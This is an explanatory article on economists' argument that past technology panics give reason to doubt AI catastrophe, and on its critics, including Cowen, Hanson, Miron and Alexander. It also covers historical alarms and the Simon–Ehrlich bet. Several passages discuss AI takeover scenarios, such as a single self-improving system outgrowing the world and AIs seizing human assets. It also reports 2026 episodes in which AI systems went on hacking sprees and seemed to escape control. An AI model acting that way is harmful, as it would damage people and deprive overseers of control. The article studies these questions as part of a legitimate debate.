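# Past technology panics as a reason to doubt AI catastrophe: the economists' argument and its critics

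## What is the argument from past technology panics?

The argument from past technology panics holds that people should doubt current warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) will end in catastrophe, because people have often feared that a new technology would ruin them, and mostly it has not. Economists are prominent among those who make this argument, but journalists, political scientists and investors make it too, and some well-known economists reject it.

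In a technology panic, many people become alarmed about a new technology, and their alarm later looks exaggerated. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* retells an early example, the complaint of a scribe named de Strata against the first printers. He feared for the morals of girls who might now read Ovid, and for his own living, since his monastery near Venice earned much of its income from handwritten books.

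John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, summarised the argument on a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He was responding to a statement, signed by hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures, which warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and displace workers on a large scale. Cochrane said people had expected monks to lose their work to movable type, wagon drivers to the steam engine and farmers to the tractor, but each time the workers found other things to do. He also recalled the alarms over the "population bomb", over resources running out and over nuclear power. Aeroplanes were dangerous at first too, he said, and people fixed the problems as they met them.

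Cochrane was talking about jobs and regulation. He did not claim that AI could never kill everyone, and he ranked "unknown unknowns" above the cyberattacks and fraud that his host had mentioned. Others apply the same history to extinction. The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025) compares warnings of extinction by AI to earlier predictions of resource scarcity and nuclear winter, which did not come true, and expresses confidence that human ingenuity will keep rogue technology in check. Nuclear winter is an awkward example because it was predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war to test the prediction.

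### Three claims inside one argument

Cochrane's answer combines three claims that rest on different evidence. The broadest is that past alarms were false. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls the alarm over AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and cites a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. The science journalist Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds against humanity surviving the century at three to one. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, cites a British prime minister's declaration, in the years after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.

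These cases are not equally strong evidence. Russell put the chance of survival at one in four, so survival does not show that he was wrong. A predicted disaster may also fail to happen either because the harm was never coming or because people acted on the warning and prevented it. A bare list of disasters that failed to happen mixes these false alarms and averted harms. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which has its own list from nuclear war through overpopulation to global warming, grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged apart from the trend.

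A narrower claim is that machines did not end work. Economists call the opposite belief the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Cochrane prefers "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistake of supposing that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine takes over is lost for good. In his account, a machine lets each worker produce more, which makes the product cheaper to make. Competition passes the lower cost on to buyers, who buy more, and output may grow so much that the industry employs more people than before. Meanwhile, new firms and trades appear. Cochrane says skilled weavers in the British textile industry of the early 1800s lost wages, while total jobs rose and clothes became cheap. The economist Michael Strain (2023) adds a finding by David Autor of MIT and his co-authors that most people now work in occupations introduced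 after 1940.

That is respectable evidence about labour markets, but it bears on extinction only indirectly, because every step of the mechanism depends on people still being alive to be hired and to buy things.

The remaining claim is that societies absorbed their most powerful technologies and came out better off. Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because people use them across the whole economy, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. Such technologies tend to spread slowly. The IMF (2025) observes that AI, like steam and electricity, will need new kinds of organisation and new ways of working before it shows its full effect, and that its contribution to productivity has so far been modest. Cochrane notes that American growth has stayed at around two to three and a half per cent a year through even the biggest technological changes.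 He draws the lesson for safety in an essay that the blogger Chand Sooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*: "There has always been time to learn, to improve, to mitigate, to correct".

Of the three claims, this one is the most relevant to catastrophe because it offers a reason why harm from technology has stayed limited. The damage came from separate accidents, and people survived each one to study it. An air crash killed the people on board, but investigators could work out what had gone wrong. The same reasoning applies to AI if its early failures are visible and survivable, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they will be.

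### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The commentary rejects this prediction and argues that readers should attend to existing harms, such as job losses and the environmental damage from data centres.

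Those harms, like misinformation and accidents, are different in kind from catastrophe. A country can recover from mass unemployment, an election full of faked videos or an explosion at a chemical plant. Sceptical writers often group such harms with catastrophe. An essay by the venture capital firm a16z lists the claims that AI will kill us all, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do awful things as parts of a single panic. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* treats a forecast of 15 million British jobs at risk and a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons as products of the same fallacies.

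Keeping the categories apart weakens arguments on both sides. Tyler Cowen (2023), an economist at George Mason University, connects the printing press with the Wars of Religion. Those wars were a disaster, but humanity survived them, so critics can't use them as a counterexample to the claim that technology has never caused a catastrophe in the narrow sense. For the sceptic, false alarms about jobs show that people overestimate the threat to jobs, but they are weak evidence about a catastrophe in the narrow sense, which nobody has ever observed.

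### The argument as numbered premises

Most versions of the argument have this form, where C is a class of past cases, such as general-purpose technologies or inventions that caused alarm.

1. AI belongs to class C.
2. Members of C rarely or never caused a catastrophe.
3. Nothing that anyone knows about AI in particular outweighs that record.
4. Therefore an AI catastrophe is improbable.

Forecasters have terms for this kind of reasoning, which a kitchen extension can illustrate. Suppose a couple's builder prices the work item by item and arrives at £60,000. This is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case itself. The couple then learn that fifteen of twenty similar extensions in the neighbourhood went over budget, typically by 30%. An overrun of that size would bring their own bill to about £78,000. They are now taking the outside view, which is forecasting from the record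 of similar cases. The twenty extensions are their reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set, here 75%. If they know nothing else relevant, 75% is also a sensible prior, the probability one gives to a claim before weighing the evidence specific to it.

Next they learn that their builder will sign a fixed-price contract. Three of the fifteen jobs that overran had such a contract, and so did three of the five that stayed within budget. Half of the six fixed-price jobs overran, so the couple can lower their estimate from 75% to 50%. The contract was three times as common among jobs that stayed within budget as among those that overran, so it cuts the odds of an overrun from 3:1 to 1:1. Premise 3 is that no one has evidence about AI that would similarly shift the odds toward danger.

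The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the contrast between inside and outside views well known in the 1990s. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method for estimating their costs. The appeal of the outside view is that the record of other people's projects already includes the kinds of unforeseen problems that planners tend to miss when they look only at their own plan.

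Someone who takes the inside view can still doubt that AI will cause catastrophe. Researchers at the Rand Corporation, whose work the Los Angeles Times describes, examined three specific routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They found that anyone attempting to cause extinction would have to overcome significant constraints, though they could not rule it out. They based this conclusion on the details of each route, without appealing to past panics.

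### Where the critics attack

Premise 1 receives the most criticism. The couple with the kitchen had an obvious reference class, but even they could have chosen a different one, such as only houses on clay soil. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates the difficulty with car insurance, where the choice of past data might shift an estimate of accident risk by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, and the essay finds that none of them shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of one. The essay is criticizing forecasters who announce a high risk, but if no class fits, the reassuring base rate is as unsupported as the frightening ones. An economist who wants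 to keep using it has to explain why past technologies such as steam engines are a better guide than animal extinctions.

Critics also attack the same premise because they see AI as an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. They hold that looms, presses and power stations were all tools, which act only as their users direct, and that the record of tools provides little evidence about agents.

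Premise 2 is a question for historians, who can ask how many of the famous alarms were false, how many warned of harms that people then averted, and whether writers who list past alarms leave out the ones that came true. The Luddites are also relevant to this premise, because their losses may have been real even though mass unemployment did not follow.

Critics answer premise 3 with evidence about AI itself. In several episodes in 2026, AI systems went on hacking sprees and seemed to have escaped their developers' control. The commentary in the Los Angeles Times argues that the systems were under their handlers' control all along, and it blames the handlers for encouraging the behaviour and then failing to keep watch. People who fear a catastrophe read the same episodes as early signs of one. City AM bypasses this dispute by arguing that everyone who sounds an alarm claims that "this time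 is different", and in hindsight it never is. Taken strictly, that rule would dismiss any evidence about a new technology, including good evidence, so it cannot replace examining the evidence.

Someone may also accept all three premises and still dispute what follows from them. The premises don't establish how low the probability of catastrophe is, and "improbable" could mean one chance in twenty or one in a million. That difference would hardly matter if the stakes were small, but when human survival is at stake, it determines whether governments should spend heavily on prevention.

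### Why economists reason this way

Economists have been answering fears of this sort for two centuries. Thomas Malthus expected population to outrun food, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Economists came to answer such fears of scarcity by stressing that high prices push people to find substitutes, economise and invent. Other fears were about machines. The commentator Roger Partridge (2026) connects the two kinds of fear through the principle that human wants always exceed the resources available, which he says explains why labour freed by machines does not lie idle. He sees the people who now expect AI to end the labour market as successors to Ehrlich and to Jeremy Rifkin, who forecast the end of work. Economics students learn these episodes as errors with a known correction, so it is natural for them to hear a new alarm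 as another such error. Cowen and his George Mason colleague Robin Hanson go furthest in applying this habit of mind to the question of extinction.

Economists are nevertheless divided. Cowen and the Nobel laureates Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz all signed the statement that Cochrane attacked. Krugman (2026) looks to history for guidance on AI but admits that this is somewhat odd, since a transformative technology is by definition unprecedented. Daron Acemoglu, another laureate, told Fortune (2026) that he would not go along with "some inchoate belief that everything will work out fine".

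In an earlier essay, Cochrane cited Acemoglu as an example of the thinking he opposes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints the essay's conclusion. Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political outcome of a new technology, yet he ends by telling readers to relax because "It's going to be great." If people are that bad at foresight, their record is a reason to doubt optimistic forecasts as well as pessimistic ones. Cowen recognizes this and recommends what he calls radical agnosticism, the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, though he too expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad.

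## Which economists make the argument, and what does each claim?

Cowen, Hanson and Jeffrey Miron, a libertarian economist at Harvard, all use the history of technology to argue that fears of extinction from AI are overdone. Cowen says nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do. Hanson says people fear change in general, and he forecasts the effects of AI from long-run economic trends, a method Cowen's argument would rule out. Miron compares today's warnings with a list of predictions that failed, and his version is closest to the numbered premises above.

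### Cowen's argument from unpredictability

Cowen published his essay in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He starts by claiming that Americans have long lived in a bubble "outside of history". For most of their lives, their country dominated much of the world and no truly radical technology upset their routines. He says AI is about to end the technological calm. Noah Smith (2023), an economist and blogger, called the essay very good the next day but strongly disagreed with its premise, because he thought truly radical change had been under way for more than a decade.

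Cowen then argues that nobody came close to predicting the final effects of fire, printing or fossil fuels. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He accepts that critics could blame it for the religious wars too, and says that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He uses these examples to show that people fail to foresee what a technology will do. He does not offer a base rate, because he does not count how many technologies there have been and how many proved harmless.

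He also argues that people who reason their way to extinction are deceiving themselves. Because destruction is easier than creation, he says, one sentence is enough to tell a story in which everything ends, but a story of society adapting has many parts that nobody can yet describe. Someone who thinks about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they think. This is why he holds to radical agnosticism, which treats extinction by AI as a distant possibility, like every other particular future. He still supports research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and has paid for some of it through his grant programme.

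Cowen expects readers to object that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He replies that people can't stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway, and that AI at least offers benefits, including cheap intelligence, help against other threats to humanity's survival and a longer American lead over China. A critic can agree that the stability is ending and still ask for a five-year delay. Cowen answers that a delay would hand the problem to China and that international cooperation is not available. Those are ordinary political forecasts, and agnosticism about the future doesn't support them.

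In an interview before the release of GPT-4, excerpted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he also said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy the world, because a language model only predicts text and does not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do so. This is an inside-view argument about the systems of the time, and it weakens as AI systems gain the ability to act. Fortune (2026) reports that he gave the economists' usual answer on jobs to an audience in New York, saying that AI will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment.

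In a later column in the Star Tribune, Cowen does appeal to the record of past technologies. He distrusts any argument that would also have held back printing or electricity, and he lists the beliefs he starts from: decentralised societies are fairly robust, the world has survived major technological upheavals, nations will always compete, and intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He admits that his critics start from different priors, and that the debate lacks the kind of models and data that economists use to argue over the minimum wage.

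### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to move from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander grants that AI may well turn out fine, and he put the chance of human extinction at 33% at the time, but he argues that ignorance is no reason for comfort. He says people had made the same mistake about timing, when they took their uncertainty about when advanced AI would arrive to mean that it was far away. Progress after 2017 then outran most expectations.

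Alexander's main example is a hundred-mile-long alien starship that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody knows what the aliens want, but hardly anyone would conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Alexander uses the example to test three things Cowen might mean.

Cowen might mean that things very rarely kill humanity, so people should assume a very low base rate until they have strong evidence against it. But no starship has approached Earth before, and Alexander shows that choosing different past cases can push the base rate for AI close to 0% or 100%.

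Or he might mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they could be long dead. If there are a hundred such stories and each is treated as equally likely, extermination seems to have a probability of 1%. Inventing another hundred would halve that figure without making the aliens any less dangerous, so counting stories cannot measure the danger.

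The last possibility is that people should treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records that Cowen responded and that Alexander answered him again, partly over whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen's essay. That complaint has some basis. Cowen expected a great deal of disruption and did not promise that everything would be fine. He based his case for going ahead partly on the benefits of AI and on rivalry with China, and none of Alexander's three readings mentions either.

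### Can agnosticism support a low number?

The best defence of Cowen is that his agnosticism also undercuts confident forecasts of doom. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die (quoted by Hanson in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, 2023). If nobody in Gutenberg's day could foresee what printing would do, there is reason to doubt that anyone can foresee what AI will do.

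The probabilities that people in the industry give look like guesses. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of extinction at about 2% and later said only that it was big enough to take seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly given a 25% chance that AI dooms humanity or that things go very badly, and once said 10%. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that AI developers are attaching probabilities to events for which they have no framework. Although Smith earlier praised Cowen's essay, he takes the danger of extinction seriously and is not one of the economists who dismiss it.

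Agnosticism is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate of 95%, but not to replace it with 1%, because someone who knows nothing about the outcome has no better grounds for the second figure. Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to answer 50%, as one might to the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" The rule fails when there are more than two possible outcomes. A wholly ignorant person would have to give 50% each to extinction, survival in great wealth and survival without it, which adds up to 150%. Alexander is still right that anyone who names a definite number is relying on some information and should say what it is, and this applies to his own 33% too.

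Extinction could come about through many different scenarios, so it could be likely even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely. Suppose someone divides the future into 1,000 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 0.1%. If humanity dies out in three of them, the chance of extinction is 0.3%, and if it dies out in 300, the chance is 30%. Working out how many end in extinction requires evidence about AI or a suitable base rate.

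Cowen's remark that destruction is easy to imagine supports his case better. If fixed-price contracts had been equally common among kitchen jobs that overran and jobs that did not, the couple would have learned nothing from their builder's contract. Cowen is in effect saying the same of arguments for doom, since clever people would find them convincing whether or not AI was dangerous. If he is right, these arguments should not change a reader's estimate of the risk, whether it began at 1% or 20%. Agnosticism can therefore be a reason to keep a low estimate despite clever arguments, but the estimate itself needs another basis, such as Cowen's belief that the world has survived earlier upheavals.

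Cowen's argument applies less to a technology's short-term effects, which he concedes people can predict, though imperfectly. A Victorian engineer could not have foreseen the commuter suburb, but he could tell that a badly riveted boiler might burst. An AI system escaping control soon after its makers switched it on would be more like the boiler bursting, so the results of tests on AI systems would be relevant evidence.

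More recently, according to Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, Cowen has asked people who expect a catastrophe to bet on it in financial markets, because growing fear should move prices before the disaster arrives. His colleague Alex Tabarrok once called a bet of this kind "a tax on bullshit". Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off.

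Someone could consistently expect AI to make chipmakers rich for some years and then kill everyone. A trader who believed this could buy Nvidia now but could not profit from the second prediction, so a shortage of bets on doom is little evidence about its probability. The Hindustan Times article adds that economists reserve the word "risk" for dangers with measurable probabilities, and that buyers and sellers of insurance do not know how to price the threats from AI because the evidence is thin. If so, calm markets are also weak evidence that the probability is low.

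### Hanson's argument from the fear of change

Cowen's colleague Hanson does make long-range predictions. In *AI risk, again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2023) observes that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If past trends continue, he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries that will last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, so he has no doubt that it will matter enormously.

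He doubts a scenario known as "foom", in which one small AI project stumbles on a powerful way of improving itself and suddenly outgrows the rest of the world, including all other AIs. He accepts that this is logically possible but finds it very far from anything in past experience. Single ventures and innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. Even in the three largest changes, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, he says large parts of the existing world grew together. He also thinks a decade is long enough for ordinary testing to reveal that an AI system is misbehaving. This is an outside view, a forecast based on past cases, but three transitions are little evidence for how long a fourth would take.

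In the same post, Hanson appeals to past panics. He says that a burst of anxiety about automation has appeared roughly every thirty years since at least the 1930s. Each time, an impressive demonstration led many people to fear that machines would soon take over all human labour, and each time they were "very wrong". These episodes are evidence that people expect such machines too early. They provide little evidence about what the machines would do once they existed, and Hanson himself expects AI to dominate the economy eventually.

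In a second post on Overcoming Bias, from the spring of 2023, he explains where he thinks the alarm comes from. Most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it to them in plausible detail, and then they become deeply uncomfortable. ChatGPT gave a great many people such a glimpse at once. Hanson argues that the future would be disturbing even without AI, and he rests this on three assumptions:

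1. Human cultures can take very different forms.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at a pace that roughly followed technological and economic change.
3. That pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three hold, our descendants will soon have values and habits very different from ours, which in AI terms makes them "unaligned". They may also arrive early enough to live alongside us, more powerful than we are and in conflict with us. Hanson considers foom a similar future. The main differences are that the descendants are machines, the change comes faster, and a single dominant AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it displaces.

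He still thinks change can do harm. He hopes that older minds could retire and live off their investments, but calls this "far from assured". In Quillette he grants that almost everyone could lose their wages in a sudden shift to an AI economy, and that most humans might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance against this. He also grants that a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize other people's assets, and that most humans might then die. Such seizures, he says, have happened before. In an earlier passage, which *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* reproduces, he likens worries about AI to worries about immigrants and rebellious youth, yet calls fears of big long-term change "deep and reasonable".

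He opposes acting on the fear because he thinks doing so could end progress altogether. Fifty years ago, he says, the public had an unusually vivid picture of a future run on nuclear energy and in effect voted against it. He believes most people would have rejected most of the changes behind modern life if they had understood them in advance.

There is some evidence that people dislike new technology in general. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an August 2023 survey in which more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The post attributes this to a preference for the status quo and a dislike of uncertainty. But the survey was about the use of AI in general, so it does not measure fear of extinction.

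Other evidence fits Hanson's explanation badly. One reader replied under his post that he and many others who fear superhuman AI, including Yudkowsky, welcome new technologies in general. Palladium looked for popular predictions of technological doom from the 1860s onward, when trains and electric light were transforming city life, and found almost none apart from a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. If fear of change were enough to produce such predictions, they should have been common then. Explaining a fear also does not show whether it is justified.

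Hanson also disagrees with the people he criticises about what would count as a disaster. He thinks it plausible that AIs will gradually come to own more than humans do, and that humans will then no longer be central to running civilisation. He notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly. If the change were permanent, it would count as an AI catastrophe even if nobody died. Sceptics can therefore cite Hanson against the claim that a single AI will suddenly exterminate humanity, but not for the view that humans will stay in charge.

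### Miron's list of failed predictions

Miron opens *Will AI Destroy the World?* with current warnings, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years. He answers them with past cases. In 1946 a committee of atomic scientists led by Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". In 1977 the computer executive Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote that online commerce would never work, and in 1998 Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. In 2007 Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said the iPhone had no chance of gaining a significant market share. Miron also cites the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment.

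He concludes that catastrophic predictions about new technologies consistently overestimate the harm and underestimate how well people adapt. Most of his cases do not fit that description. Olsen, Stoll, Krugman and Ballmer each predicted that a technology would flop, and it became more important than they expected. If their mistakes hold a lesson for AI, it is that well-informed people can underrate a new technology. The remaining cases are the automation scare, which was about jobs, and the atomic scientists' warning, which is the only one on the list about the end of civilisation. That warning could still come true because nuclear weapons still exist.

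Miron accepts that this time might be different but says he would bet against it. Hinton would make the same bet at even odds, because he estimates a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction within thirty years. Miron would have to say at what odds he would stop betting to show that he disagrees with Hinton.

Writers outside economics use the same history. Marc Andreessen (2023), an investor in technology companies, treats the fears about AI as a single panic in his a16z essay. He also claims that people own and control AI like any other technology, and that it is not killer software that will spring to life. His reassurance depends more on these claims about AI than on the record of panics. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* recalls the scribes who feared for their jobs and the newspapers that warned about radio. It also points out that AI companies preparing to sell shares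 gain from making their products sound all-powerful. GZERO Media rejects extinction as too vague a prediction but expects AI to do real damage through cyberattacks and other misuse. It calls for more regulation, whereas Hanson fears that regulation would halt progress.

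## How often have alarms about technology been false?

No technology has yet wiped out humanity, so premise 2 is true of extinction, although nobody would be left to record an exception. Sceptics usually want to draw a stronger conclusion from history, that people who warn of disaster are nearly always wrong. Checking that requires knowing what each warning predicted, whether anyone acted on it, and what happened next. The table gives this information for ten well-known alarms. "Builders" are the people developing the technology.

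| Alarm | Prediction | Severity | Did builders warn? | Did anyone act? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal exhaustion (William Stanley Jevons, 1865) | Coal would become too costly to sustain British industry | National decline | No, Jevons was an economist | A royal commission studied the reserves | Oil, gas and imports replaced British coal |
| Overpopulation (Paul Ehrlich, 1968) | Hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s | Mass death and social collapse | No | Governments promoted birth control, in places by force; crop breeders raised yields | No famine on that scale; world population more than doubled |
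| *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | Unchecked growth would hit the planet's limits within a century | Steep fall in population and industry | No, the modellers were at MIT | Rich countries cut pollution but kept growing | Metals and fuels stayed plentiful; the century ends in 2072 |
| Nuclear war (from 1945) | War would destroy civilisation or kill everyone | Up to extinction | Yes | Governments signed treaties and relied on deterrence | No nuclear attack since 1945; the weapons remain |
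| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Bacteria carrying transplanted genes might escape and spread disease | Epidemics | Yes | Researchers paused some experiments, then adopted safety rules | No such outbreak; regulators relaxed the rules |
| Grey goo (Eric Drexler, 1986) | Microscopic self-copying machines would consume all living things | Extinction | Yes, though nobody had built one | Hardly anyone | Nobody has built one since |
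| Year 2000 bug (1990s) | Computers would misread the date, and banks and power grids would fail | Serious disruption | Yes | Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs | Mostly minor faults |
| Large Hadron Collider (2008) | Particle collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth | Extinction | No, its physicists rejected the fear | Physicists reviewed the risk and went ahead | Nothing |
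| Ozone depletion (1974) | Chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer | More skin cancer, damage to crops | No, manufacturers disputed it | Governments phased the chemicals out under a 1987 treaty | A hole opened over Antarctica; the layer is slowly recovering |
| Leaded petrol (1920s) | Exhaust fumes would poison the public with lead | Widespread chronic illness | No, manufacturers defended it | Hardly anyone for about fifty years | Lead damaged the brains of children on a large scale |

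The alarm about the collider was the most clearly false of these. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that runs the machine, pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. The famine Ehrlich predicted didn't happen either, and his book wasn't the reason, because Norman Borlaug had already started work in Mexico in 1944 on the wheat that later helped to feed Asia. Jevons was wrong that Britain would be ruined, though its coal output did peak in 1913. The alarm over recombinant DNA was probably false too, but researchers took precautions from the start, so nobody knows for certain what would have happened without them.

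Doctors correctly warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, but companies sold it for decades anyway. The warning about the ozone layer was also correct, and governments averted the harm by acting on it. The year 2000 bug is harder to classify. The fault was real, and programmers repaired much of it. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

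Nobody can yet say whether the remaining three alarms were false. Nuclear weapons still exist, so a nuclear war is still possible. Grey goo would require a machine that nobody knows how to make. The computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* projected that most of the decline would come well into this century, so today's cheap metals are evidence against its assumptions about resources but don't yet show whether its forecast was wrong.

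On this scoring, four of the ten alarms were false or probably false. These are famous cases rather than a sample, so that fraction isn't a base rate. It is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because only the alarms about nuclear war, grey goo and the collider raised that possibility, and only the one about the collider has been properly tested.

### A bet on five metals

Economists who distrust alarms often cite a wager that Paul Ehrlich lost to Julian Simon. Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife Anne, predicted much more than famine. According to Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, the couple considered India doomed and wrote that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, expected resources to become cheaper as population grew. He gave the economists'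 usual answer to fears of scarcity, and added that the price of a scarce material would eventually fall below its level before the shortage.

Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* gives the terms of Simon's bet with Ehrlich. Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. In October 1980, Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, made an imaginary purchase of $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, divided equally among the five. Simon would pay them the difference if the metals cost more after inflation ten years later, and they would pay him if the metals cost less. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The real price had fallen by 36%, which is $360 in 1980 dollars and about $570 in 1990 dollars.

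*Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) tested whether Simon was right or had picked a good decade by replaying his bet with Ehrlich, using the same metals, for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%, and 59% of twenty-five-year bets. The decade of the actual bet, which began in 1980, was among the fifteen worst for him.

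Human Progress, which shares Simon's optimism, replies that the right measure is how long a worker must labour to buy the metals. By that measure, Simon wins 54.2% of 110 ten-year periods up to 2019. He wins 69.9% excluding years when the United States was at war, an exclusion based on a war clause in the original contract. But that clause cancelled the bet only if the country was at war on one day in September 1990, and the contract had no provision about wages. The result of Kiel and colleagues is therefore the relevant one for the terms the two men signed. The working time needed to buy the basket fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019, mainly because wages rose much faster than metal prices. That fall supports Simon's general outlook better than the bet does.

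Two other criticisms concern the design of the bet. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats it as a financial trade and examines what each man could have known in 1980. It finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses the metals and their amounts carefully. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices measure a resource's scarcity relative to others, not how much of it remains, so Simon had not correctly predicted scarcity either.

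Ehrlich offered Simon a second bet, which Simon refused in 1995, according to *Care to Wager Again*. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) says the offer listed fifteen trends that would worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, average temperature, air pollution in Asia and the loss of species. Simon thought these trends were too remote from human welfare. Carbon dioxide and temperature both rose over that decade. Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, recalled another wager that ended a few months after Simon's bet with Ehrlich. The climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 on record warmth and won within six months, though his opponent, Hugh Ellsaesser, thought he had been lucky.

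A single bet is too small a test to show whether pessimists are usually wrong. Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation is stronger evidence for the sceptics than his bet on metals, because the famine did not happen, whereas the result of the bet depends on how it is calculated.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The closest thing to a systematic count of false alarms is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. It examines a criticism of the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict a suspected hazard before science has proved that it does harm. Opponents say the principle will lead governments to regulate dangers that don't exist, and they have published many examples, which the chapter checks.

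For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false positive. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For that evidence, they looked first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and to individual journal articles only if neither had reviewed the subject.

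| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics overlooked other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

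The other three false positives were American too: the 1976 campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease. Two of the four, the flu and maize cases, had little to do with fear of a technology.

Four of the 88 cases, or under 5%, were false positives, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". The figure depends heavily on their definition, which was built to measure bad regulation and so leaves out alarms that regulators rightly ignored. For example, most people would call the MMR vaccine scare a false alarm, since large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, but it does not count here because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

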